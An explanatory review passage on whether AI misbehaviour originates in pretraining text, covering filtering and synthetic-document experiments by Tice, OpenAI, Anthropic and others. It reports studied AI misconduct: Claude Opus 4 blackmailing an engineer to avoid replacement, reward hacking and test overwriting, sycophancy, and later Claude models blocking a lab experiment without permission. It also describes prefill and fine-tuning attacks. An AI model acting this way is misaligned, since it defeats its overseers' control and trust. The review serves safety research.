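### What post-training changed

Tice and colleagues next gave all the models the same post-training. They also tested versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only late in training. One kind received about 500 million tokens of these documents in midtraining alone, and the other received them in the extra billion tokens at the end. Both started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one.

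The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. After post-training, the prompt told each model that it was an AI assistant, in wording close to that of the earlier test.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 41 |
| Filtered | 31 | 31 |
| Misaligned AIs throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Misaligned AIs in midtraining only | 67 | 47 |
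| Misaligned AIs at the very end | 74 | 48 |
| Aligned AIs throughout | 9 | 12 |
| Aligned AIs in midtraining only | 6 | 20 |
| Aligned AIs at the very end | 1 | 14 |

The differences shrank but didn't disappear. With no description of the model in the prompt, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 35% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The benefit of the documents about well-behaved AIs was more robust. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had these documents throughout training chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

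Post-training made the models pretrained with added text about aligned AIs somewhat worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which teach a model to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users, and the test questions, which are about an AI that deceives people or seeks power.

Before post-training, documents added late in pretraining had the largest effect, whether they raised or lowered the rate. The last billion tokens, half of them synthetic, were enough to move the rate from 45% to 1% or 74%, though the synthetic documents made up less than 0.1% of all tokens. After post-training, documents about aligned AIs worked best when they had been present throughout pretraining, and almost as well when they were added only at the very end. A developer could therefore test such documents on an existing model for a small fraction of the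 price of training a new one.

The most surprising result, in the third row, is that the model whose training included documents about misaligned AIs throughout ended up at 27%, well below the unfiltered model's 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, an idea from earlier research on toxic text. Their results give this some support, because adding the same kind of documents late left the models worse than the unfiltered one.

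Before post-training, the model with misaligned documents throughout chose misaligned actions 51% of the time, compared with 67% for the midtraining-only model, even though it had the same amount of misaligned text in midtraining plus ten times as much in pretraining. Its rate had also dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while it was still training on such documents. The researchers found no clear mistake in their set-up that would explain either result.

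If early exposure to some documents can make a model resistant to a failure, deleting them could make the failure worse. A researcher using a removal test would then wrongly conclude that the documents did not contribute to the failure, or even that they improved the model's behaviour. To trace a failure, a researcher would need to know when in training a document appeared, as well as whether it did.

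The researchers also tested whether further training would return the models to their earlier habits. They trained the models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises unrelated to safety, and each model stayed close to its rate at the end of post-training. The researchers had first reported the opposite, based on a smaller test in which the unfiltered model seemed to lose its gains, but they dropped the claim when the pattern disappeared with more data. Other differences between single models in this study could disappear in the same way.

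### What else could explain the results

**The blocklist removed much more than stories about dangerous AI.** Tice and colleagues designed it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of such text while removing less than a tenth of the corpus, and they accepted many false positives. The flagged documents were mostly about science, software, biology, the military and government. One was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking and briefly mentioned a conflict between intelligent species. The word "transformer" alone was enough to remove a document, so articles on electrical equipment may have been removed too.

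The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as hostile text. Even if removing text about AI caused the whole 14-point fall, the experiment couldn't show whether removing the hostile part was responsible. Testing this would require a model trained with only the hostile text removed.

The researchers did not include a random-removal baseline. A fair one would delete a random 9.3% of the documents and fill the gap with repeats, as they did for the filtered model. It would also guard against differences between training runs, since the unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, while the filtered model and the ones with documents throughout pretraining were new runs.

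**The documents resembled the questions.** Each synthetic document was generated from a question, the action to take and the action to avoid. The writing model was told not to repeat the options word for word, but each document is still in effect a worked answer. The fall from 45% to 9% therefore looks more like the result of practice on similar questions than a change of character.

The held-out questions are only a partial safeguard because, although they came from a different book, the same model wrote them in the same style and format. Two collections of stories about good AIs, which the researchers added to midtraining in filtered models, provided a better test. One contained public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steady AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. The other featured a virtuous entity with an invented name, often not as the main character. aggliu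 had worried about this remedy. Neither collection was nearly as effective as the scenario documents, even though the rewritten novels contained 881 million tokens and the scenario documents used in midtraining contained 500 million.

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that resemblance to the questions may be the main reason for the difference. They also point out that most of a novel is plot and scenery, and little of it describes what the AI does. The result with the invented entity was still somewhat encouraging, because the model chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model did when the prompt told it that it was that entity.

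The multiple-choice questions don't test how a model acts. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told it was helpful and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions measure obvious misalignment. But a model that recognises the approved answer could give it and still act otherwise. The researchers could not check for this because the models they trained are too small to carry out long tasks with tools.

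Tice and colleagues did only one training run of each kind, so the error bars, mostly one to two points, only reflect differences between prompts. They cite research suggesting that training is fairly stable across random seeds, and they saw similar effects at several points in midtraining. The fall to 9% is too large to be noise, because every model trained on text about aligned AIs scored far below the unfiltered one. The 14-point effect of the filter is less certain, and the six-point effect of the misaligned documents could easily be random variation between runs.

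Adding the documents slightly reduced general ability. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% on seven standard benchmarks, the filtered model 48%, and the model given documents about aligned AIs throughout pretraining 45%. Most of that model's loss came from two reasoning tests, where its scores each fell by 11 points. A general loss of ability would push answers towards guessing, so it would not explain a rate as low as 9%.

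The filter's effect can also be compared with ordinary differences between models. With the same prompt, Tice and colleagues measured failure rates of 30% for Llama 2 7B, 13% for OLMo 2 7B and 14% for Olmo 3 7B. Olmo 3 was trained on a corpus drawn largely from the web, yet with fuller post-training it scored about as well as the best of their own models. Other parts of training can evidently outweigh whatever natural text about AI contributes to these failures.

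### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested whether the effect holds in a model closer to a commercial product. Tomek Korbak and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, roughly 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, all from the collection Tice and colleagues had released. The third version skipped this stage.

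All three models then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training, which could have masked the effect of the documents. They ended with similar general abilities, so differences in competence can't explain differences in behaviour.

On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the same order as in Tice and colleagues' study. The model with aligned documents did best, the model without documents came second, and the model with misaligned documents did worst. But the gaps were smaller, especially on the held-out questions, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had.

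OpenAI then used seven tests in which the model answers in conversation. They measured:

- compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models
- deception, in contexts taken from real ChatGPT traffic
- concern for human well-being in difficult trade-offs
- broadly misaligned answers of the kind seen in emergent misalignment
- willingness to blackmail a person who threatens to replace the model
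- willingness to remove safety checks when they get in the way of a goal
- answers to 150 questions about the model's own goals and preferences

The models pretrained with aligned documents and those pretrained with misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven measures. The models given aligned documents blackmailed less, but those given misaligned documents scored better on concern for human well-being.

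These tests come closer than the two-choice questions to measuring whether several failures respond to one change in the data. The same 340 million tokens shifted blackmail in the expected direction and concern for well-being in the wrong one. Deception and the removal of safety checks were about the same as with the opposite documents. If these failures had a common source, most of them should have moved in the same direction. The documents may have been too weak to move the others, since OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens might not be enough.

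Both models trained on the documents did at least as well as the model without them on all seven tests, and clearly better on blackmail and well-being. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the documents helped by making the subject of alignment more prominent, whichever choice the AI in the story made. But the model without documents had no extra training, so the gains may have come from extra training on any text. Training a version on 340 million tokens of unrelated text would show whether the documents' subject mattered.

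To test the models as agents, OpenAI used scenarios from the evaluation company Apollo Research that tempt a model to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, along with coding tasks that have no honest solution. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The model trained with aligned documents did best on the tests for colluding with other agents and falsifying logs, and worst on checking long documents.

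Reinforcement learning changed the models more than the documents did. On the conversation tests other than blackmail, all three models became more aligned during reinforcement learning, even though it contained no safety training. This supports AI Futures Project's claim that later training overwhelms the documents' effect. Tice and colleagues had found that differences between models survived post-training, but their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, while that of Korbak and colleagues did. The differences Tice and colleagues found also survived mainly on the two-choice questions, which resemble the documents.

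OpenAI's result also agrees with the oddest finding from the smaller models, that text about misaligned AIs sometimes made a model behave better. Korbak and colleagues have no firm explanation but, like Tice and colleagues, suspect that a model may learn to avoid a failure more quickly if it has seen that failure in its training data. They add that documents about AI tests might teach a model to recognise when it is being tested, in which case better scores would not mean better behaviour.

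OpenAI did not repeat the filtering experiment, the one that concerns text models ordinarily train on. It compared added documents with other added documents, or with none, so its negative results don't show whether a large model would behave differently if its training data had never contained Hal or essays on AI risk.

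## Adding documents: Anthropic on reward hacking and blackmail

OpenAI's midtraining test is an example of what Anthropic calls synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have one model write thousands of texts that look like ordinary web pages, then train a pretrained model further on them before turning it into an assistant. Anthropic has used the method to test whether training on text about one failure can cause several kinds of failure, and to investigate why its model Claude resorted to blackmail in a test. Its explanation of the blackmail made the news in May 2026, but the evidence for that explanation is weaker than the headlines suggested.

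### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

The researchers first decide what the documents should claim. A language model then lists document types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, splits each type into narrower ones, and drafts several documents for each. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), another copy of the model rewrites every draft, and a final scoring step removes the weak ones. The model being trained learns from these documents first, then from a small set of ordinary chat transcripts that teach it to hold a conversation.

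Kutasov and colleagues also tried putting the same information into chat answers, and the model learned the facts less well. They suggest that a model learns most of its knowledge from pretraining documents, so it treats documents as information about the world. A chat answer full of unfamiliar claims may instead teach it that the assistant makes things up.

Because the researchers choose the dose, experiments of this kind can't show that an ordinary corpus contains enough such text to produce a behaviour.

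### Documents that describe reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the point of the task, for example by rewriting the tests that a program has to pass. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. One set (150 million tokens) describes a world in which Claude reward hacks whenever it can, and the other (92 million tokens) describes a world in which it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but contain no worked examples of it. Words related to reward hacking appear about equally often in both sets, so the sets differ mainly in what they claim about Claude.

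Hu and colleagues first tested the models without any post-training. In a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the rate of reward hacking was 4.1% before training on the documents, 7.2% after the "always" set and 2.9% after the "never" set. In the largest model of a separate internal series, the rate was 4.7% before training on the documents, 9.1% after the "always" set and 3.5% after the "never" set. Two other models in that series each responded to only one of the sets.

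They then gave the Haiku models a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answers, and measured several behaviours. One set of tasks tempted the model to cut corners, for example by exaggerating a phone's strengths in a review. To test for sycophancy, they used prompts in which a user described their politics and then asked a political question. To test whether the model would overwrite tests, they showed it the code that would grade its program, with a comment pointing out that it could overwrite the test. In every case they told the model that nobody overseeing it would see its scratchpad.

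| Behaviour | After "always" documents | After "never" documents | After fuller post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rose | Fell | Slight rises remained, some possibly noise; falls survived reinforcement learning only |
| Reasoning about how to get reward | Rose | Rose slightly | Small rises remained |
| Deception | Rose | No change | Rise gone, except for a small one in one variant |
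| Political sycophancy | Rose | Fell | Gone after supervised training on Anthropic's production data; patchy otherwise |
| Attempts to overwrite tests | Rose from 0.02% to 0.09% | 0.01% | Zero or close to it |

Documents about one failure therefore changed several others, which few of the experiments on common origins have shown. The sycophancy result is the most useful, because agreeing with a user's politics looks very different from cheating on a task. However, Hu and colleagues chose sycophancy as a subtle form of reward hacking, since agreeing can please whoever gives the reward. An article on reward hacking could easily mention flattery as an example. Hu and colleagues released all the documents, so anyone could delete the ones that mention flattery, repeat the training, and see whether sycophancy still rises.

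Even if the failures shared a source here, fuller post-training did not remove them equally. Either supervised training on conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers removed nearly all the added deception and test overwriting, but left some of the added sycophancy and reward hacking. Hu and colleagues applied the two kinds of training separately and expect using both in sequence, as a developer would, to remove more.

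Some effects can also stay hidden after post-training, so tests of only the finished assistant can miss them. In a side experiment, all the models reasoned very little about reward after supervised training. When the researchers then put them in an environment that rewarded hacking, all of them hacked more, but those trained on the "always" documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

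The researchers call the work preliminary, and the way they added the documents was unnatural. They trained the models on each set three times, all at the end of pretraining, though most of the change came within about 59 million tokens. The models also became slightly worse at writing correct code.

### The blackmail test and three explanations

In a 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 worked at a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that the model often threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being shut down.

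According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of runs. The longer technical post by Kutasov and colleagues lists three possible reasons:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally rewarding this kind of behaviour.
2. The behaviour spread from some other part of post-training, such as training for capabilities.
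3. The safety training had gaps, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on habits from pretraining.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, whereas in the test it read and sent emails on its own.

### Evidence for habits from pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which it could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved quite often as "Claude", and significantly more often under other names. They interpret this to mean that safety training had attached good conduct to the character Claude, and that under another name the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way it predicted an AI would behave.

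They then tried to change that expectation. A pretrained model wrote 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests. A model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less than one that wasn't trained on them. Training on a much larger set of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The rate kept falling as the researchers added documents, up to about 350 million tokens.

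The other evidence comes from chat transcripts. The researchers trained Sonnet 4 on different sets of them and averaged its misconduct over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added chat data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| The assistant resists a temptation much like the one in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of temptation, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
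| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| A user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Every transcript in the second row showed the right behaviour in nearly the right situation, but two-thirds of the misconduct remained. The responses in the third row came from a model given extra instructions to think about honesty, rules and human oversight. The researchers deleted those instructions before training. The quality of the answers also affected how well the advice data worked. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct rose to 19%.

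These results show that the safety training could have been better. They are weaker evidence about where the blackmail came from, because better training would help whatever the origin.

Kutasov and colleagues observe models during reinforcement learning to rule out the first two explanations. A smaller, Haiku-class model did not get worse during this training. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the baseline improved a little. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it provides evidence about the first explanation and little about the second, which concerns the rest of post-training.

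The appendix has better evidence. Before any reinforcement learning, a model trained only on pretraining data and the generic chat transcripts blackmailed more than 60% of the time. So reinforcement learning doesn't seem necessary for the behaviour, though the transcripts came from a production reinforcement learning run and might have passed on some habits from that run.

### From "most likely" to "responsible"

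A habit from pretraining could come from many kinds of text. The technical post says in a single sentence that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. It gives this as the reason for trying the stories, but the experiments that follow do not test it. Anthropic's summary for general readers attributes the blackmail to the pretrained model and does not mention science fiction as the source.

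Anthropic was more definite on X. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes its statement, which said the company believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", and that post-training had made it neither worse nor better. "Internet text" is broader than science fiction, since it also covers essays and research papers about the dangers of AI. But "original source" is stronger than "most likely", and it applies to the blackmail itself, whereas the technical post discussed the model's general expectations of AI characters.

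Press reports dropped more of the qualifications:

- The headline of the Euronews report by Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, keeps the attribution to Anthropic but turns a belief into a finding.
- Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes both the statement and the technical post, and describes the misconduct as primarily the result of such text.
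- The Next Web (2026) called this, "on one reading", the simplest possible explanation, and wrote that Claude did what the stories said it would do.
- IFLScience reported that the model was a bit more likely to blackmail under another name. The technical post reports the name effect for research sabotage and calls it significant.

### Reasoning from the remedy to the cause

In *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, Simon Lermen objected to Anthropic's statement on X, using "hyperstition" to mean self-fulfilling misalignment. He thinks models probably get some of their bad behaviour from playing characters in pretraining text. But Anthropic had claimed more narrowly that the characters were evil AIs, and Lermen offered two other explanations that fit the same results.

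In the first explanation, the model learned blackmail from stories about people. The emails mention an affair and a replacement, which usually lead to blackmail in thrillers, so the model plays a disgruntled employee who happens to be an AI. In the second, reinforcement learning gave the model a weak drive for power, and the model used its general knowledge of the world to predict that blackmail would work. In either case, training on many stories about kind AIs could overwhelm the habit.

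The design of the test makes the thriller explanation more plausible. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people" who had never thought about the risk. A scenario written to be dramatic invites a dramatic continuation, whether or not it includes a robot. Kutasov and colleagues also say the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story.

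An invented calculation shows how little the remedy can do to separate these explanations. Suppose all three are equally likely at first: text about evil AIs, stories about human blackmailers, and a drive learned in reinforcement learning. Suppose also that stories about good AIs would reduce blackmail with a probability of 90% if the first is true, 80% if the second is, and 70% if the third is. After seeing the reduction, the probabilities are

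evil-AI text: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) = 37.5%

human blackmailers: 0.8 / 2.4 = 33%

reinforcement learning: 0.7 / 2.4 = 29%

The remedy's success has hardly changed the probabilities of the three explanations. Suppose Anthropic pretrained a model without text about evil AIs and blackmail became less frequent. If that result had a probability of 80% under the first explanation and 10% under each of the others, the probability of the first explanation would rise from 33% to 80%.

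Anthropic has reported no such pretraining run. Its steps for dealing with a fault include training with and without a suspected reinforcement learning environment, but Kutasov and colleagues report no equivalent comparison for the suspected text. The closest experiment is the small-scale filtering study by Tice and colleagues, which had no baseline that removed data at random.

The advice data is the clearest example of why a remedy is a poor guide to the cause. Training on three million tokens of advice to users nearly eliminated the misconduct, including blackmail, even though a person, not the AI, faces the dilemma in those conversations. This result doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because it had been trained on too little good advice. OpenAI's midtraining study supports the same point, since its model blackmailed less even after training on documents about misaligned AIs.

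The stories also lack a suitable control. Kutasov and colleagues compared training on them with skipping that stage. They are unsure why such stories work, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. Stories about decent human employees would be a useful comparison, because if those reduced blackmail just as much, we would have reason to doubt that AI characters play a special role. Phantom transfer is also possible with the larger document sets, because Claude wrote them and could have passed on its own habits regardless of their content.

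### How Anthropic could reply

Anthropic could say that the main question was whether the fault lay in post-training or pretraining, since a developer would fix bad rewards differently from a gap in training. Its evidence on that question is fairly good. The high blackmail rate before reinforcement learning makes a drive for power an unlikely explanation, but it is also what one would expect if the model had learned from human thrillers.

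In a second defence, a commenter on Lermen's essay argued that pretraining text is a plausible cause. Stories work, and keep working after further training, which the commenter took to show that expectations formed in earlier training affect how the assistant behaves. The commenter also pointed out that the most effective fix need not reverse the cause, so the success of the advice data is no argument against an origin in fiction. This is right, but it also means that Anthropic can't use the success of the stories as evidence for that origin.

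The company could also cite its own reward-hacking study, in which training on documents about a badly behaved Claude made the model behave worse. That shows text about AI can make a model behave worse when the model is trained on a lot of it in one block. However, those documents described Claude by name, and fuller post-training removed most of the effect.

Anthropic could run a more direct experiment without pretraining a new model. It could further train three copies of the existing pretrained model on equal amounts of text, one on text about AIs that resist shutdown, one on text about people who blackmail their employers, and one on text about neither. If blackmail rose most in the first copy, the claim on X would have some support.

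A different kind of evidence suggests that pretraining and post-training may both be responsible. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes a paper in which Anthropic's researchers found that models that learned to cheat in reinforcement learning became misaligned more broadly. Adding one line to the training prompt saying that the cheating was acceptable prevented this. The researchers hypothesise that pretraining had taught the model to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the line broke the association. If so, removing either the cheating or the pretraining text behind the association would reduce the broader misalignment, so calling only one of them the source would be misleading.

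### Other misbehaviours

Anthropic also ran its models through an automated assessment covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the blackmail test lowered the rate on that test but did not improve results on the broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. The advice data did better, with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among the chat datasets compared. The documents about the constitution improved every measure on a lighter version of the assessment, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

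This makes it less likely that the documents and the advice only taught the model to pass three tests. It also suggests that blackmail and other failures have something in common that training can change, such as the model's idea of what kind of character it is playing. But the failures may not share an origin in the data. The constitution covers honesty, human oversight and much else, so documents about it may, like the mixed documents of Tice and colleagues, have corrected each failure separately. A model that learns good reasons for its conduct might also improve in many ways at once even if it had learned each bad habit from different data.

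Later tests also found failures that the new training had not removed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put newer models in a simulated AI lab where a planned experiment would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Five Claude models trained with the new methods (Opus 4.5 and later) blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 39 of 100 runs, though they always told the team. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by testing them on Opus 4.5, so the rate is little evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the original blackmail test. The training that eliminated the blackmail still left much of the tendency to override the people in charge, although the two may look like forms of the same failure.

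## Other corpora with something removed

Anthropic has not reported pretraining a model without stories about evil AIs, but researchers have removed other kinds of text from pretraining data and measured the effects. Filtering out one scientific subject left models with little knowledge of it, but filtering out offensive or unsafe text has had much less predictable effects on behaviour.

### Filtering out a dangerous subject

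In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to build open models that know little of the biology useful for making a biological weapon. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and a little further training is usually enough to undo safeguards added in post-training, so they tried to keep the knowledge out from the start. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the same as those of Tice and colleagues, and went through the same amount of pretraining and midtraining.

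The filter works in three steps:

1. A language model listed the technical terms in 15,231 papers that experts had chosen as examples of the subject. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in ordinary biology, which left 6,178.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two stayed in the corpus. In pretraining, about 8% of documents had two or more.
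3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and removed those it judged to be on the subject.

The word list caught 98% of the labelled test documents on the subject, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The researchers also trained models without the third step, instead deleting everything the word list flagged.

To measure the knowledge, they used a public multiple-choice test on related biology that is not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so they dropped the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model saw each option separately, and its answer was the one it gave the highest probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing scores 25% in the first two columns. General ability is the average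 of four standard benchmarks.

| Filter | Options shown | Options not shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list alone | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list in pretraining, classifier added in midtraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Classifier in pretraining only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, filtering removed only a third to a half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because some questions still gave away their answers.

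The study had no random-removal baseline. This matters less here than in most of the experiments on AI failures, because four separately trained models lost the same knowledge and none lost general ability. Deleting 8% of documents at random would also leave most of the relevant biology in place. To check whether the filtered models were just less used to multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave filtered and unfiltered models extra training on about 99,000 documents in that format. Both gained two points.

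Each model took about 15,600 H100-hours, or $31,000 at the price used for Olmo 3. The contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000. The filter added less than 1% to the computation.

### Missing or only hidden

A removal test can't show whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it. To test for hidden knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject. The models resisted relearning it for all 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

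They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. The same check would be useful for AI failures. If deleting some training data stopped a model from resisting shutdown, but brief fine-tuning on unrelated text brought the resistance back, the deletion probably had not removed its source.

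When a prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, so filtering does little if a model can search the web. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. O'Brien and colleagues also caution that their models are weaker than other open models of the same size, had no chat training, and were tested only on questions with four possible answers. Stronger attacks might succeed, and removing so much text could change a model in ways that benchmarks miss.

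Adding false information didn't help. The researchers had Claude rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the altered versions into midtraining, but this often raised the models' biology scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit flaws in the questions.

### Why dispositions are harder to remove

A model can't infer an obscure laboratory fact from unrelated text such as recipes and sports reports. Few documents state the fact, and they share a technical vocabulary, so a word list can find them. Questions about the fact also have right answers, so a test can show whether the model can still answer them after those documents are removed.

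A disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, has none of these advantages. Flattery, for example, requires no special information. Thank-you letters, product reviews and polite emails contain some of it, so no list of words would pick out the documents that teach it, and deleting some of those documents would leave many others.

O'Brien and colleagues propose roughly this distinction to explain why filtering worked for them when other groups found that filtering toxic text could make models easier to attack. They tested it on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of them pretrained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model resisted only slightly better than the unfiltered one. It was considerably more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

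This comparison is suggestive, but the results for knowledge and for dispositions come from different models, filters and tests. Measuring both in one set of filtered models would be more convincing. One exception is harmful compliance, which is a disposition, but much of it in OLMo 2 came from preference pairs that Xiao and Aranguri could find and delete. The number of documents that teach a behaviour, and whether the remaining data can teach it too, may matter more than whether it counts as knowledge or a disposition.

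### Unsafe answers from safe text

Deleting every document that states a fact may not be enough if a model can infer the fact from other documents. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Forward statements go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), and backward statements go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only backward statements about harmful effects counted as unsafe, because they tell someone how to hurt a person.

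They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of such statements, then trained them to refuse harmful requests. All the models refused when asked directly. The researchers then attacked each model in two ways, by writing the first word of its answer and by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

The model still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of the first kind of attack and 43.2% of the second after every unsafe statement was filtered out of its pretraining data. It had learned from the forward statements which drugs cause harm, and from statements about harmless drugs that a statement can be reversed. A second model, trained on data in which the unsafe statements were reworded as warnings, gave harmful answers more often, in 43% and 62% of the attacks.

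Also removing the forward statements about harm brought both rates close to zero. But the model's accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%, because it had lost much of what it needed to answer them.

Calling the filtered data "safe" is an overstatement, because it still named the drugs that cause heart failure. The experiment therefore shows that a fact can remain in the data in another form, which is less surprising than harmful behaviour appearing with no source in the data. The experiment's world is also tiny and built from templates. Even so, it clearly shows two kinds of documents causing a behaviour together, which a ranking of single documents can represent badly. Attribution might well miss the forward statements, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence scores drop sharply when a training sentence gives the same facts in the reverse order.

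Li, Tang and colleagues got better results by adding text. They inserted a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each segment of the training documents. The attacks then succeeded 7.6% and 2.2% of the time, and the model answered 75% of harmless questions correctly.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied one disposition, toxicity, by varying how much toxic text models saw in pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a constant amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two models trained for each share. Each run took less than 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, which is under $400 at the price used earlier.

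They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic: an instruction in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and steering the activations away from a direction that represents toxicity. The table shows the toxicity of the models' answers to one set of 3,000 prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Effect" is the change caused by adding the 4chan text.

| After pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text | Effect |
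|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 | +8.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | −3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | −20.0 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | −17.2 |

Training on the forum posts made the pretrained model more toxic, but after every treatment, the model trained on them was less toxic than the model trained without them. A second set of prompts gave the same pattern. By the counterfactual definition of origin, the posts are a source of toxicity in the pretrained model but protect against it after treatment.

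Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i, with direction vᵢ, as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of i = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

All the directions have length 1, so if toxicity overlaps with slang at 0.8, removing one unit of toxicity also removes 0.8 units of slang. At an overlap of 0.4, it removes half as much slang. In a toy network, a feature became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the Olmo models, simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxic text slightly better when 25% of the training data was 4chan text than when none was, by about one percentage point on average. This gain is small compared with the differences in the table,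 so it may not fully explain them.

The amount of toxic text also matters. After preference training, toxicity was 38.9 with no 4chan text, 27.5 with 10% and 29.3 with 20%. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% would therefore reduce toxicity a little, and cutting it from 10% to zero would increase it a lot. A researcher who deleted progressively more of a suspected source, the usual remedy for redundant data, could see the failure shrink and then grow. There were signs of a similar reversal in the smaller models trained on stories of misaligned AIs, but only from single runs.

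One deletion can therefore push two failures in opposite directions even if the same documents affect both. Suppose post-training targets flattery but not resistance to shutdown. Deleting their common source might then leave the finished assistant more prone to flattery and less prone to resisting shutdown. Measuring both failures before and after post-training would reveal this, whereas testing only the finished assistant would suggest two separate origins.

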